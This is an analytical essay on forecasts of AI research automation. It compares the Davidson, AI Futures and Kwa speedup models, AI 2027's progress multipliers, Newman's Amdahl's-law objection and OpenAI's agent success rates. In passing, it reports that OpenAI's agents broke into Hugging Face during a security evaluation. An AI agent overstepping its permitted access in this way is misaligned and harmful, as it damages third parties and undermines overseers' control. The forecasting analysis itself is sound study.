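The next table applies the three models' formulas to automated shares of 50%, 90% and 99%. For illustration, Davidson's row uses an elasticity of 0.5, the median across research fields in Jones and Ahmadpoor's study, rather than his own setting. The row shows only a labour speedup, because progress in his model also depends on how many chips are available at each date. The AI Futures rows assume unlimited AI labour on the automated coding tasks. Both progress multipliers assume constant computing power, staff and research taste.

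| Formula | $f = 0.5$ | $f = 0.9$ | $f = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, labour speedup, $\sigma = 0.5$ | 4* | 100* | 10,000* |
| AI Futures Model, coding uplift | 2.8* | 32* | 1,000* |
| Kwa, labour speedup | 2 | 10* | 100* |
| AI Futures Model, progress multiplier | 1.2* | 1.8* | 2.9* |
| Kwa, progress multiplier | 1.2* | 1.6* | 2.6* |

An asterisk marks a figure calculated from the equations, not published by the modellers. The AI Futures multipliers use the value of 20 for unlimited coding labour, and Kwa's use a return to labour of 0.21.

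The labour rows differ because the models use different elasticities between tasks. The elasticity is 0.5 in Davidson's formula, one third in the AI Futures Model and zero in Kwa's model. The speedup is the Amdahl ceiling raised to the power 2, 1.5 or 1 respectively, so the gap between the models widens as the unautomated share shrinks. The models also define the automated share differently. In the AI Futures Model, $f = 0.99$ means 99% of coding, which could be about half of all research, while in Kwa's model it means 99% of everything researchers do.

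At 99% automation, the AI Futures labour figure is ten times Kwa's, but the progress multipliers are 2.9 and 2.6. The AI Futures Model takes the square root of coding labour and then limits the result by the supply of chips. Kwa raises labour to a low power in a single step. In both models, most of the extra labour has little effect on progress unless computing power grows too.

The return to labour is much less certain than the small difference between 2.9 and 2.6 suggests. At 99% automation, the AI Futures multiplier could be anywhere from 1.3 to 5.5, using the ends of its range for unlimited coding labour. Kwa's range for $\alpha$ gives 1.6 to 5, and his later rule of thumb, with an exponent of 0.55, gives 13. Uncertainty about this exponent therefore matters more than uncertainty about the exact elasticity between tasks when estimating how much faster AI would improve at a given automated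 share.

Research taste could change the ranking. If AI doubles a company's average taste while coding automation stays at 99%, the AI Futures multiplier rises from 2.9 to nearly 6. Kwa's model has no equivalent input because it includes choosing experiments in the work that AI gradually takes over.

The formulas give the speedup for each share of automated research, but not the date when that share is reached. The next table therefore shows calculations of how much effective compute must grow for AI to take over more of the work on each automation curve. Both logistic curves use the same steepness, $\beta = 0.4$, so that they differ only in their ceilings, although the AI Futures Model sets the steepness separately from data on uplift, time horizons or revenue.

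| Automation curve | 50% to 90% | 90% to 99% | 99% to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, straight-line interpolation | 100-fold | 2.8-fold | 1.1-fold |
| Logistic with a 105% ceiling, as in the AI Futures Model | 110-fold | 13-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Logistic with a 100% ceiling, as in Kwa's model | 240-fold | 400-fold | never |

If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, going from 90% to 99% automation takes about five months on Davidson's path, a year on the curve with a 105% ceiling, and two years and four months on Kwa's. The three paths differ much less between 50% and 90%, where the increases in effective compute they require differ by less than a factor of 2.5. Data from a laboratory that has automated half its research would therefore do little to show which curve is right.

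### What a twofold acceleration would imply

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues revised their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the effects of the different causes multiply and the total acceleration was twofold, AI alone sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

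Such a multiplier is hard to reconcile with the middle of Kwa's ranges. With $\alpha = 0.21$, it requires a labour speedup of about 12, or an automated share of 92%, but in January he estimated the share at 25% to 50%. Even with $\alpha = 0.35$, the highest value in his range, the required share is 78%. In the AI Futures formula, if taste is unchanged and unlimited labour gives at most a factor of 20, the multiplier requires a coding uplift of about 22, close to what the developers expect of an Automated Coder. Raising that limit to 201 lowers the required uplift to about 7.

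These calculations are rough, partly because METR's estimate covers all AI progress and the equations describe only the software part. Several explanations are possible. AI may have taken over much more research since January, extra labour may matter more than the models assume, better research taste may account for some of the gain, or METR's estimate may be too high. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence from their report. Outsiders therefore cannot check which explanation is right.

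Lifland and colleagues now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 if no one deliberately slows development. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. They published quickly and acknowledge that the modelling may contain errors, but they doubt any would overturn the main conclusion. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the probability for 2027 somewhat below 50%.

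## Can research run tens or hundreds of times faster if some steps stay slow?

If METR's estimate is right, AI now makes progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times faster. The AI 2027 scenario ends with a speedup of 2,000 times. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) defined four milestones in AI ability and estimated a progress multiplier for each, rather than calculating the speedup from the share of research that is automated. Their multipliers count only improvements to algorithms and assume nearly constant computing power.

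| Milestone | What the AI can do | Progress multiplier | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best engineer's coding, 30 times faster | 5 | 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The best researcher's whole job, 30 times faster | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best researcher | 250 | 95 years |
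| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, vastly better than the best person | 2,000 | |

At each of the first three milestones, the company can also run 30 copies of the AI for every human researcher it would have employed. The times in the last column are medians, and the four years applies only if the first superhuman coder isn't already a superhuman researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that it would be. Together the steps would take people more than a century without AI, but the median forecast with the multipliers is 13 months. These forecasts are very uncertain. For the last step alone, the 80% range is 2.4 years to a million years if people work without AI, and a few days to more than 100 years with the multipliers.

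### How AI 2027 arrived at its multipliers

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster, while people would still choose the experiments and interpret most of the results. If coding used to be half of the work, Amdahl's law limits the overall research speedup to just under 2 times. They estimate a speedup of 5 times by arguing that fast coding also lets a company use its chips better.

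Today a company divides its chips among several teams, because if one team had them all, they would sit idle while it wrote code. Raising a team's share from 20% to 100% might make its project only 1.5 times faster. If AI writes the code almost instantly, the chips stay busy, and the same increase could make the company's most important project five times faster.

Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that this flexibility speeds up research by a factor of 1.5 to 3. Their other estimates are a factor of 1.2 to 2 from smaller experiments, 1.2 to 2 from fewer wasted runs, and 1.1 to 1.5 from more elaborate experiments. They also allow for a loss of up to a fifth because copies of one AI share blind spots. The product is about 5.8, and they settled on 5.

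For the superhuman AI researcher, multiplying a longer list of guesses in the same way gave a speedup of 417. They rejected this as too high, and acknowledge that it also counts against the speedup estimate of 5. They used two other calculations instead.

In one calculation, Kokotajlo and Lifland start with every researcher working 30 times faster. Each researcher then has a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thought, and they expect this to cut the progress made in that hour to 22% of what it was. Thirty times 22% makes progress about 7 times faster. They multiply this by 3 for having 30 times as many workers, by 2.5 for raising everyone to the level of the best, and by roughly a half for the lack of diversity, which makes progress about 26 times faster overall.

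The 22% comes from a poll of six AI safety researchers. Their median answer was that with a tenth of their computing power they would work at 60% of their current speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered that to 40%, because frontier research uses more computing power, and then extrapolated to a thirtieth of the computing power. Without the adjustment, a similar extrapolation would make the first factor about 14 instead of 7.

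The other calculation uses interviews with five current or former employees of AI companies. They were asked how much faster AI would progress if each colleague had 30 AI copies working 30 times as fast, and their answers averaged about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this, because about half of overall progress comes from computing power, and multiplied by the same 2.5 for quality. The result was 24, so they chose 25 for the milestone.

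The two largest multipliers depend on research taste. The earlier survey of eight researchers also asked about taste alone. Their median estimate was that a company whose staff all had the best taste would progress 3.25 times faster than one whose staff all had median taste. A superintelligent researcher is, by definition, above the best human by twice the gap between the best and the median. Multiplying 25 by 3.25 twice gives about 264, rounded down to 250. The multiplier for superintelligence is another 8 times larger, a rough guess marked down from a naive estimate of about 18.

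### Newman's objection

Steve Newman's *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* objects that speedups of more than 1,000 are possible only if nearly every detail of the research process speeds up, and it calls forecasts of such speedups "pricing to perfection". Under the strict form of the law, a speedup of 5 leaves room for eight hours of unaccelerated work in what used to be a 40-hour week. A speedup of 25 leaves about an hour and a half, 250 leaves ten minutes, and 2,000 leaves 72 seconds.

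A commenter on Newman's essay suggested that Amdahl's law might work in AI's favour, because perhaps one step is unusually slow for people and AI that is very good at that step would remove the main delay. Newman replied that nobody had named such a step, and gave a counterexample. Suppose AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. AI becomes vastly better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but barely helps with the other ten. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so research can run at most 100 times faster. If all 200 activities took equal time, the ten would make up 5% of the work and the limit would be 20 times.

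### Better experiments instead of faster ones

Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated a simpler version of this objection. They imagine an AI that is very good at choosing experiments but poor at carrying them out, in a laboratory where people spend half their time carrying them out. Amdahl's law seems to limit the gain to a factor of 2, but it limits how many experiments people can complete in a month, not how much they learn from each. If the AI picks experiments that are each five times as valuable, the laboratory makes five times as much progress from the same number of experiments.

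Newman doubted that this compensates for every bottleneck, since AI progress is not simply the speed of running experiments multiplied by how well researchers choose them. He also thought that choosing good experiments is an advanced skill, which AI will probably acquire well after it can run them. Lifland disagreed about the timing and regarded taste as a general multiplier that doesn't depend on many separate skills.

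Choosing better experiments can reduce the delay from a slow step that comes with every experiment, because a laboratory that needs fewer experiments goes through the step less often. But it doesn't shorten a step that comes with every improvement, such as a safety test that each new model has to pass. If such tests took 5% of the work for each unit of progress, research could run at most 20 times faster, however good the experiments were.

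### What Newman conceded

Ryan Greenblatt replied that the milestones already rule out the ten neglected activities. A superhuman AI researcher has to outperform human researchers at any activity that would otherwise slow the work. An AI 2027 author qualified this slightly, saying that the AI could be worse than people at a few activities, but not by much, because it still has to do the whole job 30 times faster. An AI that barely helped with 5% of the work would therefore not have reached the milestone.

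Even if AI is only as good as people at Newman's ten activities, doing them faster raises the limit on the speedup. If these activities make up 1% of the work and AI does them 30 times faster, the limit rises from 100 to 3,000. At this milestone, the automated share $f$ in Amdahl's formula is essentially 1, so the speedup depends on how fast AI works and how many chips it has for experiments.

Newman accepted this in *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. He had taken "AI researcher" to mean someone who does what people with that job title do, and had assumed that much of the work of producing a better model was not part of that job. He withdrew his expectation that Amdahl's law would limit progress once AI reached each milestone. Because the milestones demand much more than he had thought, he said he might raise his estimate of how long it will take to reach them.

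This moves the disagreement from the size of the multipliers to the dates. If the ten awkward activities take AI another decade to learn, the multiplier of 25 may be correct and still arrive a decade later than forecast. (Lifland and Greenblatt both expect AI to become capable of most research tasks at around the same time, which would leave few stragglers.)

### What survives of the objection

Newman conceded more than he needed to about the first milestone. A superhuman coder has to do every engineering task, but people still choose the experiments, so Amdahl's law still applies. His later essay, *When Decades Become Days*, points out that automating 80% of the work would not be nearly enough for a fivefold acceleration, because progress also depends on chips and data. About 95% would have to be automated, by Kwa's rule of thumb for converting labour into progress, unless AI helped in some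 other way, such as by improving the choice of experiments.

The AI Futures Project has since moved closer to Newman's view, and its newer model assumes smaller speedups before full automation. By the calculation in the previous section, that model's Automated Coder speeds up progress only about 1.8 times if research taste stays the same. The fivefold speedup from a superhuman coder is therefore the least well supported of AI 2027's multipliers up to full automation, and the rest of the acceleration builds on it.

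Data are another possible bottleneck. AI 2027's multiplier covers improvements to algorithms, and Lifland told Newman that he would treat data collection separately. If a better model needs new data from doctors or lawyers who work no faster than before, it will arrive later than the multiplier implies. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI-generated data to ease this shortage.

Some data come only from using a product in the world. *When Decades Become Days* gives the example of Waymo, the self-driving car company, which rented a parking lot next to two apartment buildings in San Francisco. At night, when many idle cars crowded into the lot, they began honking at one another, which apparently nobody at the company had foreseen. In the AI 2027 scenario, AI becomes superhuman at business strategy with little opportunity to run a business. The need for such data is a better argument against the multiplier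 for superintelligence than against the multiplier of 25, because an AI company can test research skills on its own projects without waiting for customers.

The largest remaining question is how much AI can accomplish with a fixed number of chips. Greenblatt considers pure mathematics, which he assumes for simplicity needs no computing power. If someone copied the 1,000 best mathematicians a billion times each and ran the copies at 1,000 times human speed, he would expect mathematics to progress more than 1,000 times faster. The variety of tasks in mathematics would not prevent this, because the copies could do all of them. Something other than labour would therefore have to prevent a comparable speedup in AI research, and he thinks the obvious candidate is computing power for experiments.

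Newman suggests how a speedup of 2,500, his figure for the end of the scenario, might come about:

- AI chooses experiments that are 10 times as informative.
- It learns five times as much from each one.
- It avoids bugs that would otherwise have wasted half of them.
- It needs 25 times less computing power per experiment.

These factors do multiply to 2,500, but he thinks any one of them would be a remarkable achievement. The product is also sensitive to the size of each factor, and would be about 156 if each were half as large.

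Greenblatt considers large gains of this kind plausible. He guesses that the median employee of an AI company is about 10 times worse at using computing power than the best one, and he sees no sign of diminishing returns within the human range. An AI two steps of this size above the best employee would be 100 times better. But in the survey behind AI 2027, the equivalent gap in research taste was 3.25, so two steps would give a factor of only about 10. Because the forecast squares the gap, a threefold difference between the estimates for people becomes a tenfold difference for superhuman AI. Neither estimate comes from a measurement. Greenblatt thinks AI 2027's multipliers are too high, though he also thinks people alone would need somewhat less time between milestones than the scenario assumes.

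### A company fifty times slower

Newman still found the very high speedups hard to believe, and said this might be a failure of his intuition. A commenter asked him to imagine an AI company with only 300 employees, all of mediocre ability, who think and write code 100 times more slowly than normal. If that company would make far less progress than OpenAI on the same chips, then a company with more researchers, who are also better and faster, should make far more progress than OpenAI.

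*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) works out this comparison in detail for three companies. All three use the same total amount of computing, equal to one Nvidia H100 chip running for 10 million years, but spread it over very different lengths of time.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
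| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality | Median at a leading AI company | A rapidly expanded leading AI company | The world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers who each think 50 times faster than a person. SlowCorp's staff are 50 times slower than NormalCorp's. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would match all of SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of the time or less. If going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp speeds up progress at least as much, full automation would make algorithmic progress at least about 10 times faster. His best guess is around 20 times.

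The comparison takes into account that larger teams share work less efficiently. SlowCorp has a fifth as many staff as NormalCorp, and AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many as NormalCorp. If useful labour grows with the number of staff to the power 0.7 between SlowCorp and NormalCorp, and to the power 0.3 between NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp, it rises about threefold at each step.

The argument depends on extra labour speeding up research by as much as losing labour slows it down, which isn't necessarily true. Suppose labour and chips contribute equally to research and combine with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Starting from a balance between the two, cutting labour a hundredfold would make research 50 times slower, but raising it a hundredfold would make research only twice as fast. With an elasticity of 1, research would become 10 times slower or 10 times faster. It is therefore consistent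 to believe that SlowCorp would be nearly useless and AutomatedCorp only a little faster than NormalCorp.

Greenblatt illustrates this possibility with a wheat farmer, for whom losing most of the water ruins the crop but having 100 times more hardly helps. He doubts that AI research is in such a position, because the computing power used for it has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since the AlexNet image classifier of 2012, and researchers kept making progress throughout. He also imagines researchers 50 times slower than us. They could regard their own pace as the natural balance point, but they would be wrong to expect no benefit from reaching ours. Unless someone can show that today's ratio of labour to chips is special, he thinks we should expect a similar benefit from becoming 50 times faster ourselves.

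One commenter objected that the scarce input may be experiments close in size to the largest training runs. The number of those never rose much, so the growth in computing power would prove little. Greenblatt answered that AI researchers could aim for a smaller final model and run many experiments near that size. He estimated that training a model with a thousand times less computing power would set them back a little over four years of algorithmic progress. The commenter found this strategy plausible but doubted that researchers could have invented reasoning models by experimenting on systems as weak as GPT-2.

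Another commenter argued that the thought experiment exaggerates how slow SlowCorp would be. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher, and today's methods suit a company with far fewer. A research field that had always worked under SlowCorp's conditions would have developed training runs that finish within a day and automated much of the tuning. A company using those methods would still be slower than NormalCorp, but by less than we first assume, so we should also infer a smaller speedup for AutomatedCorp. The commenter had no idea how fast that field would be, which is a fair reason to distrust any particular number from the thought experiment.

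A commenter also objected that 1,000 research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and thought a speedup of 10 more likely than 20. Greenblatt replied that even under a severe penalty for parallel work, having 50 times as many researchers is equivalent to about a fivefold increase in speed. AutomatedCorp's researchers also think 50 times faster, and duplication does not reduce that gain.

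I find no objection here that rules out a tenfold speedup, and nothing in the argument that establishes one.

### What if AI replaced every researcher?

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden start their 2025 model for Forethought from the same situation, when AI takes over all AI research. They assume that 30 AI systems replace each researcher. Each system is as capable as the person it replaces and thinks 30 times faster, so labour rises 900-fold. They collected estimates from several methods for the initial speedup, which is how much faster software then improves than it did in 2020–2024.

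| Method | Initial speedup |
|---|---|
| Interviews with five researchers, asked for the total | 10 |
| The same interviews, multiplying separate sources of speedup | 28 |
| AI 2027's estimate of the effect of having less computing power per researcher | 21 |
| AI 2027's lists of specific gains | 5 for a superhuman coder, 417 for a superhuman researcher |
| A simple economic model | 15 |

The economic model raises labour to the power 0.5 because chips become scarcer relative to researchers. Thinking 30 times faster therefore speeds up progress by a factor of about 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers speeds it up by a factor of only 2.8, because the model also includes a penalty for parallel work. Multiplying the two factors gives a combined speedup of about 15.

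These estimates are less independent than they appear in the table. AI 2027 used the five interviewees' answers to arrive at its estimate of 24, and two more rows come directly from AI 2027. The economic model is separate, but Davidson and Houlden assumed the values of its exponents.

They chose a range from 2 to 32 with a median of 8, which is lower than nearly every entry in the table. Part of their reason is that weaker AI will already have sped up research and found the easiest improvements before full automation, so the final step will add less. They call the choice conservative and say there is room for reasonable disagreement.

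The range also fits the uncertainty about how much extra labour helps when chips are scarce. If the speedup equals the increase in labour raised to some exponent, 900 times the labour gives a speedup of 8 with an exponent of 0.31, and the ends of the range correspond to exponents of 0.1 and 0.51. Kwa's model for METR uses exponents of about 0.1 to 0.35, which would give speedups of 2 to 11, while his later exponent of 0.55 would give 42. A tenfold speedup at full automation is therefore well within what these models allow, even though the training runs and experiments themselves go no faster. A speedup in the hundreds would also require AI to become much better than people at deciding what to do with the chips.

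Even the median speedup of 8 applies only to software. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to growth in computing power, and their model holds computing power constant after full automation. If software progress became eight times faster, AI as a whole would therefore improve about four times as fast as in recent years.

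## Will the last research tasks be automated slowly or all at once?

Davidson and Houlden estimate an eightfold speedup once AI has replaced every researcher. How abruptly that speedup arrives depends on how long the last few kinds of work take to automate. The three paths described earlier all reach 90% automation within about four years, then diverge widely. If the automated share rises by ten percentage points a year, AI goes from 90% of the work to 99% in eleven months, and to all of it about five weeks later. If the share left to people halves every year, going from 90% to 99% takes three years and four months. If automation levels off at 95%, AI never reaches 99%.

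AI could become able to do the last research tasks at nearly the same time (a close finish), or it could take over most of the work while a few tasks still need people for years (a slow tail). A close finish could still come late. If AI stayed at 80% of the work for a decade and then learned the rest within months, research would run at up to five times its old speed for ten years and then accelerate abruptly.

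### Why some tasks may hold out

Developers train many of a model's skills by letting it attempt a task many times and rewarding the attempts that succeed. This requires a quick, reliable way to tell success from failure. If automatic tests take a minute to check a bug fix, one machine can score 480 attempts in an eight-hour day. But a choice of research direction may take three months to prove right or wrong, and the laboratory never learns what the alternatives would have produced.

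Steve Newman makes a similar point in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. If a laboratory can't judge the quality of a model's answers on subjective tasks, he doesn't see how it could quickly improve the model at those tasks, no matter how much of its other work is automated. He also expects fields such as law and business planning to need their own training data and evaluation methods, probably with help from experts in them.

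Some kinds of judgement may be easier to train than this suggests. A large laboratory has records of thousands of past experiments and could train a model to predict their results. The model might then learn to recognise promising experiments of the kinds people have already tried, but perhaps not experiments of new kinds.

Agents can also struggle with tasks that are easy to score. METR (2026) tested them on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. After spending more than $10,000 on preliminary runs, METR put the agents' "expenditure horizon", roughly the budget up to which they are as good a use of money as human experts, at between $0 and $3,000. METR's very rough estimate is that each further 1% improvement costs $2,500 in human labour, so even $3,000 would buy an improvement of only about 1%. The results date from July, before OpenAI released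 its latest models, but they suggest that agents can complete many separate coding tasks and still add little to a training method that people have already optimised.

New work can also appear while AI takes over old work. At OpenAI, researchers' documented time on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. It grew faster after July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation.

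Suppose AI does 90% of the old research work, and safety makes up half of the remaining tenth. If each unit of progress then needs 77% more safety work from people, the maximum speedup falls from 10 times to about 7 times. OpenAI's figure doesn't show that the requirement has grown by that much, because the company hired new safety researchers and moved others from different projects. AI may also take over some of the new work. But the growth in safety research is an example of capable agents creating work for people.

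Newman's more general reason for caution is that large projects usually take longer than planners expect, even when the planners allow for delays. He mentions the programmers' 90–90 rule, a joke that the first 90% of a program takes 90% of the time and the last 10% takes the other 90%. One of the AI 2027 forecasters accepted that their method might share this bias. This bias is a reason to expect later dates, but it doesn't identify any task that will be especially hard for AI.

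The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued in a 2026 keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning, *What will be left for us to work on?*, that no milestone in a company's laboratory will suddenly put all AI researchers out of work. His claim is about jobs across the whole field, so it could hold even if one company automated its last research tasks almost all at once, because universities and other companies could take years to follow.

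### Why they may fall together

Greenblatt and Lifland expect AI to master most research tasks at around the same time. In his reply to Newman's essay, Greenblatt made an exception for vision and physical tasks. Lifland based his view on an intuition that research taste is the key skill and carries over fairly well between domains, though he agreed that domain expertise helps and that speedups will vary by domain.

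Choosing a research direction, designing an experiment and interpreting a surprising result all require some research taste, meaning a sense of which ideas are likely to work. If taste is one general ability, training that improves it could make AI capable of all three tasks at about the same time. Greenblatt and Lifland offered no measurements to support this in their replies. The same assumption could make full automation come either earlier or later, because if taste proves hard to train, people will keep doing all the tasks that depend on it for longer.

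Some evidence from other kinds of work suggests that AI improves at many tasks together. According to IBM's *AI’s advance is steady, not sudden, study finds*, researchers at MIT analysed more than 17,000 evaluations of AI on text-based tasks across the US labour market. They compared a "crashing wave", in which AI fails at a type of task for a long time and then suddenly masters it, with a "rising tide", in which its success rate improves across tasks of different lengths and difficulties at the same time. They found mostly rising tides. AI could already do about half to three quarters of the tasks to a minimally sufficient standard without human edits, and the study projects 80% to 95% by 2029 if the trend continues.

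Those are ordinary office tasks, and a result that is just good enough for them may be useless in frontier research. A rising tide can also leave work for people if AI can attempt every task but sometimes fails, because people then have to check everything it does. Suppose a task used to take a person three hours, checking AI's result takes 18 minutes, and the person redoes the whole task whenever AI fails.

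| AI's success rate | Average human time per task |
|---|---|
| 46% | 1 hour 55 minutes |
| 90% | 36 minutes |
| 99% | 20 minutes |
| 100%, but people still check | 18 minutes |

As long as people check everything, research in this example can run at most ten times faster. If the laboratory checks only one result in ten once AI reaches 99% accuracy, average human time falls from 20 minutes to about two, but about nine results in every thousand are then wrong without anyone noticing. A decision to trust AI more could therefore remove much of the remaining human work at once, across many kinds of task. A more cautious laboratory could reduce its checks gradually, or keep checking everything.

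### Will laboratories and their AI concentrate on what is left?

A task that is hard to automate becomes more valuable to automate as AI takes over the others. Suppose a task used to fill 2% of researchers' time. When AI does half of all research, the task fills 4% of the time people still spend working. When AI does 96%, the task fills half of that time, and automating it would double the speed of research. The laboratory then has a strong reason to collect data on the task and train a model to do it. Researchers who spend half their day on the task also produce many more examples for the model to learn from.

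This incentive affects how much a laboratory will spend, but spending may not solve the problem. A task may be among the last to be automated because nobody knows how to score it, and ten times as much computing power doesn't give researchers a way to do so.

AI can also help automate the remaining tasks by writing practice problems, building training environments and analysing failures. Whether the last tasks are automated in quick succession depends on how quickly they get harder to automate. Suppose AI already does half of the work and needs one year to take over half of what is left. By Kwa's rule of thumb, each halving of the remaining share makes AI progress about 1.46 times faster if computing power stays the same. Suppose also that work on automating further tasks speeds up by the same factor. The table shows how long four halvings take, depending on how much more effort each one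 requires than the one before.

| Extra effort for each new halving | Time from 50% to 97% automation | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 years | Full automation within another eight months or so |
| 46% | 4 years | The remaining share keeps halving every year |
| 100% | 6.8 years | Each halving takes longer than the last |

If the share of research tasks left to automate would halve every year without AI's help, adding that help leads to full automation, provided each halving is no harder than the last. If each halving is twice as hard as the one before, the help is too weak to keep the last tasks from being automated slowly. No one has measured how fast the difficulty grows, and more chips or a better training method could change the answer.

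### What OpenAI's agents do without help

In his 2025 essay, Newman suggested tracking how wide a range of research tasks AI speeds up. If AI sped up a steadily widening range of tasks at least modestly, that would count against his argument that the last tasks will be automated slowly. Large gains on a fixed set of tasks, or no decline in the need for human supervision, would support it. OpenAI has since published enough about its own research to apply part of this test.

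In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. But in the six months before the report, people still intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

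OpenAI's next report, in November, therefore gives success rates for agents working on their own. OpenAI estimates that between March and October, unaided success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The success rate on the longer tasks went from a little over half that on the shorter ones to about three quarters. Success rose at both lengths, which fits a rising tide better than a wave that stops at a particular task length.

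The rates differ much more by type of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI with more from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) and a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Communication, analysis and research infrastructure are broad categories, while the other rows are more specific tasks.

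| Type of work | Agents' estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building training and evaluation environments | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

The task with the lowest rate is a kind of programming. Developers can test fairly easily whether such code works and how fast it runs, so the difficulty of checking judgement can't fully explain today's uneven results. More training of the usual kind may be enough for AI to learn tasks like this. The 29% rate for building environments is harder to reconcile with the argument that the last tasks will be automated close together, because laboratories need those environments to train AI on whatever it still does badly. At present, AI often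 fails at the work that would most directly speed up its own training.

### Which tasks enter the success rates

The success rates cover only tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, so a rate of 46% does not mean that AI has automated 46% of research. Suppose a researcher delegates 30 hours of tasks in a 40-hour week, keeps ten hours of decisions, and nobody needs to check the agents' work. If agents succeed at 46% of the delegated work, the automated share is about 35%. If they succeed at all of it, the published success rate is 100%, but the automated share is 75%, which makes research four times faster.

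The mix of delegated tasks has also changed, and Infobae (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from this change rather than from better models. If researchers have learned which tasks suit the agents, success rates will have risen faster than the agents' ability. But if researchers now delegate harder tasks of the same length, success rates understate the improvement in ability.

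For its September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks succeeded and left out those with uncertain outcomes. This sensibly keeps errors out of the data, but it probably also excludes many of the tasks that matter most to whether the last stage of automation is slow. For example, a wrong choice of research direction rarely produces an outcome that a classifier can detect within the same week.

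The two readings from March and October say little about when the tail will end, even for the delegated tasks. Several simple curves pass through 23% and 46%:

- A straight line reaches 99% in February 2028, a month before OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher.
- A logistic curve reaches 99% around the middle of 2029.
- If failures keep falling by the same percentage, about 30% every seven months, success reaches 99% only in 2033.

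A curve that levels off at 80% would fit just as well. The gap between 2028 and 2033 comes entirely from the choice of curve, so it would remain even if OpenAI's estimates were exact. To narrow it, outsiders would need success rates for a fixed set of tasks as they approach 100%, including the tasks researchers now keep for themselves.

OpenAI also tracks its models' general ability with an internal version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's version has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year since late 2024 on Epoch AI's own version. The two use different benchmarks, so the difference isn't evidence that OpenAI is progressing faster. At 16.4 points a year, OpenAI's models gained a little under ten points between March and October, while their success on the two-to-four-hour tasks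 doubled. General ability can improve steadily while particular work is automated rapidly, when many tasks are just beyond what AI can do.

The supply of agents has grown faster still. According to Infobae, each researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per calendar day by October, 11 times as much as in May. If an agent's hour were worth a person's hour, that would be enough labour for a 6.7-fold speedup once 85% of the work was automated. Agent hours are probably worth less on average, since many of the tasks fail. But a laboratory that already has plenty of agents can speed up quickly when they become able to do another task, so a shortage of agents would do less to slow the speedup if the last tasks were automated close together.

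### Who decides and who has the ideas

Epoch AI's task list divides research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running training and evaluations, analysing results, and communicating them. The phases help identify work that AI has not reached, but they are too broad for predicting what it will do next. For example, OpenAI's agents succeed more than twice as often at monitoring training runs as at launching them, although both tasks belong to the running phase.

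OpenAI used the six phases to classify the tokens, or pieces of text, that its coding agents produced. Output grew in every category between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure dominated in January, and technical help and the monitoring of runs then grew notably. High-level planning remained a very small share of the total.

That small fraction is weak evidence that AI contributes little to planning. An agent may need thousands of lines to write a program but only one sentence to recommend dropping the project. The researchers Owen interviewed also spent relatively little of their time on planning, so AI could take over all of it and still write few tokens about planning. The amount of time people still spend on planning would be better evidence.

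OpenAI's November report has more direct evidence on ideas. The company asked researchers to say who came up with the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, launched in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the same day as the report. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI considers the newer model the first it has released externally to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

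Researchers who worked on pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training, credited people with every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. Infobae reports that one of them credited Codex with key insights. Another said that the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in safety monitoring and in post-training, the later stages that shape a model's behaviour, credited people with every idea they named for both models.

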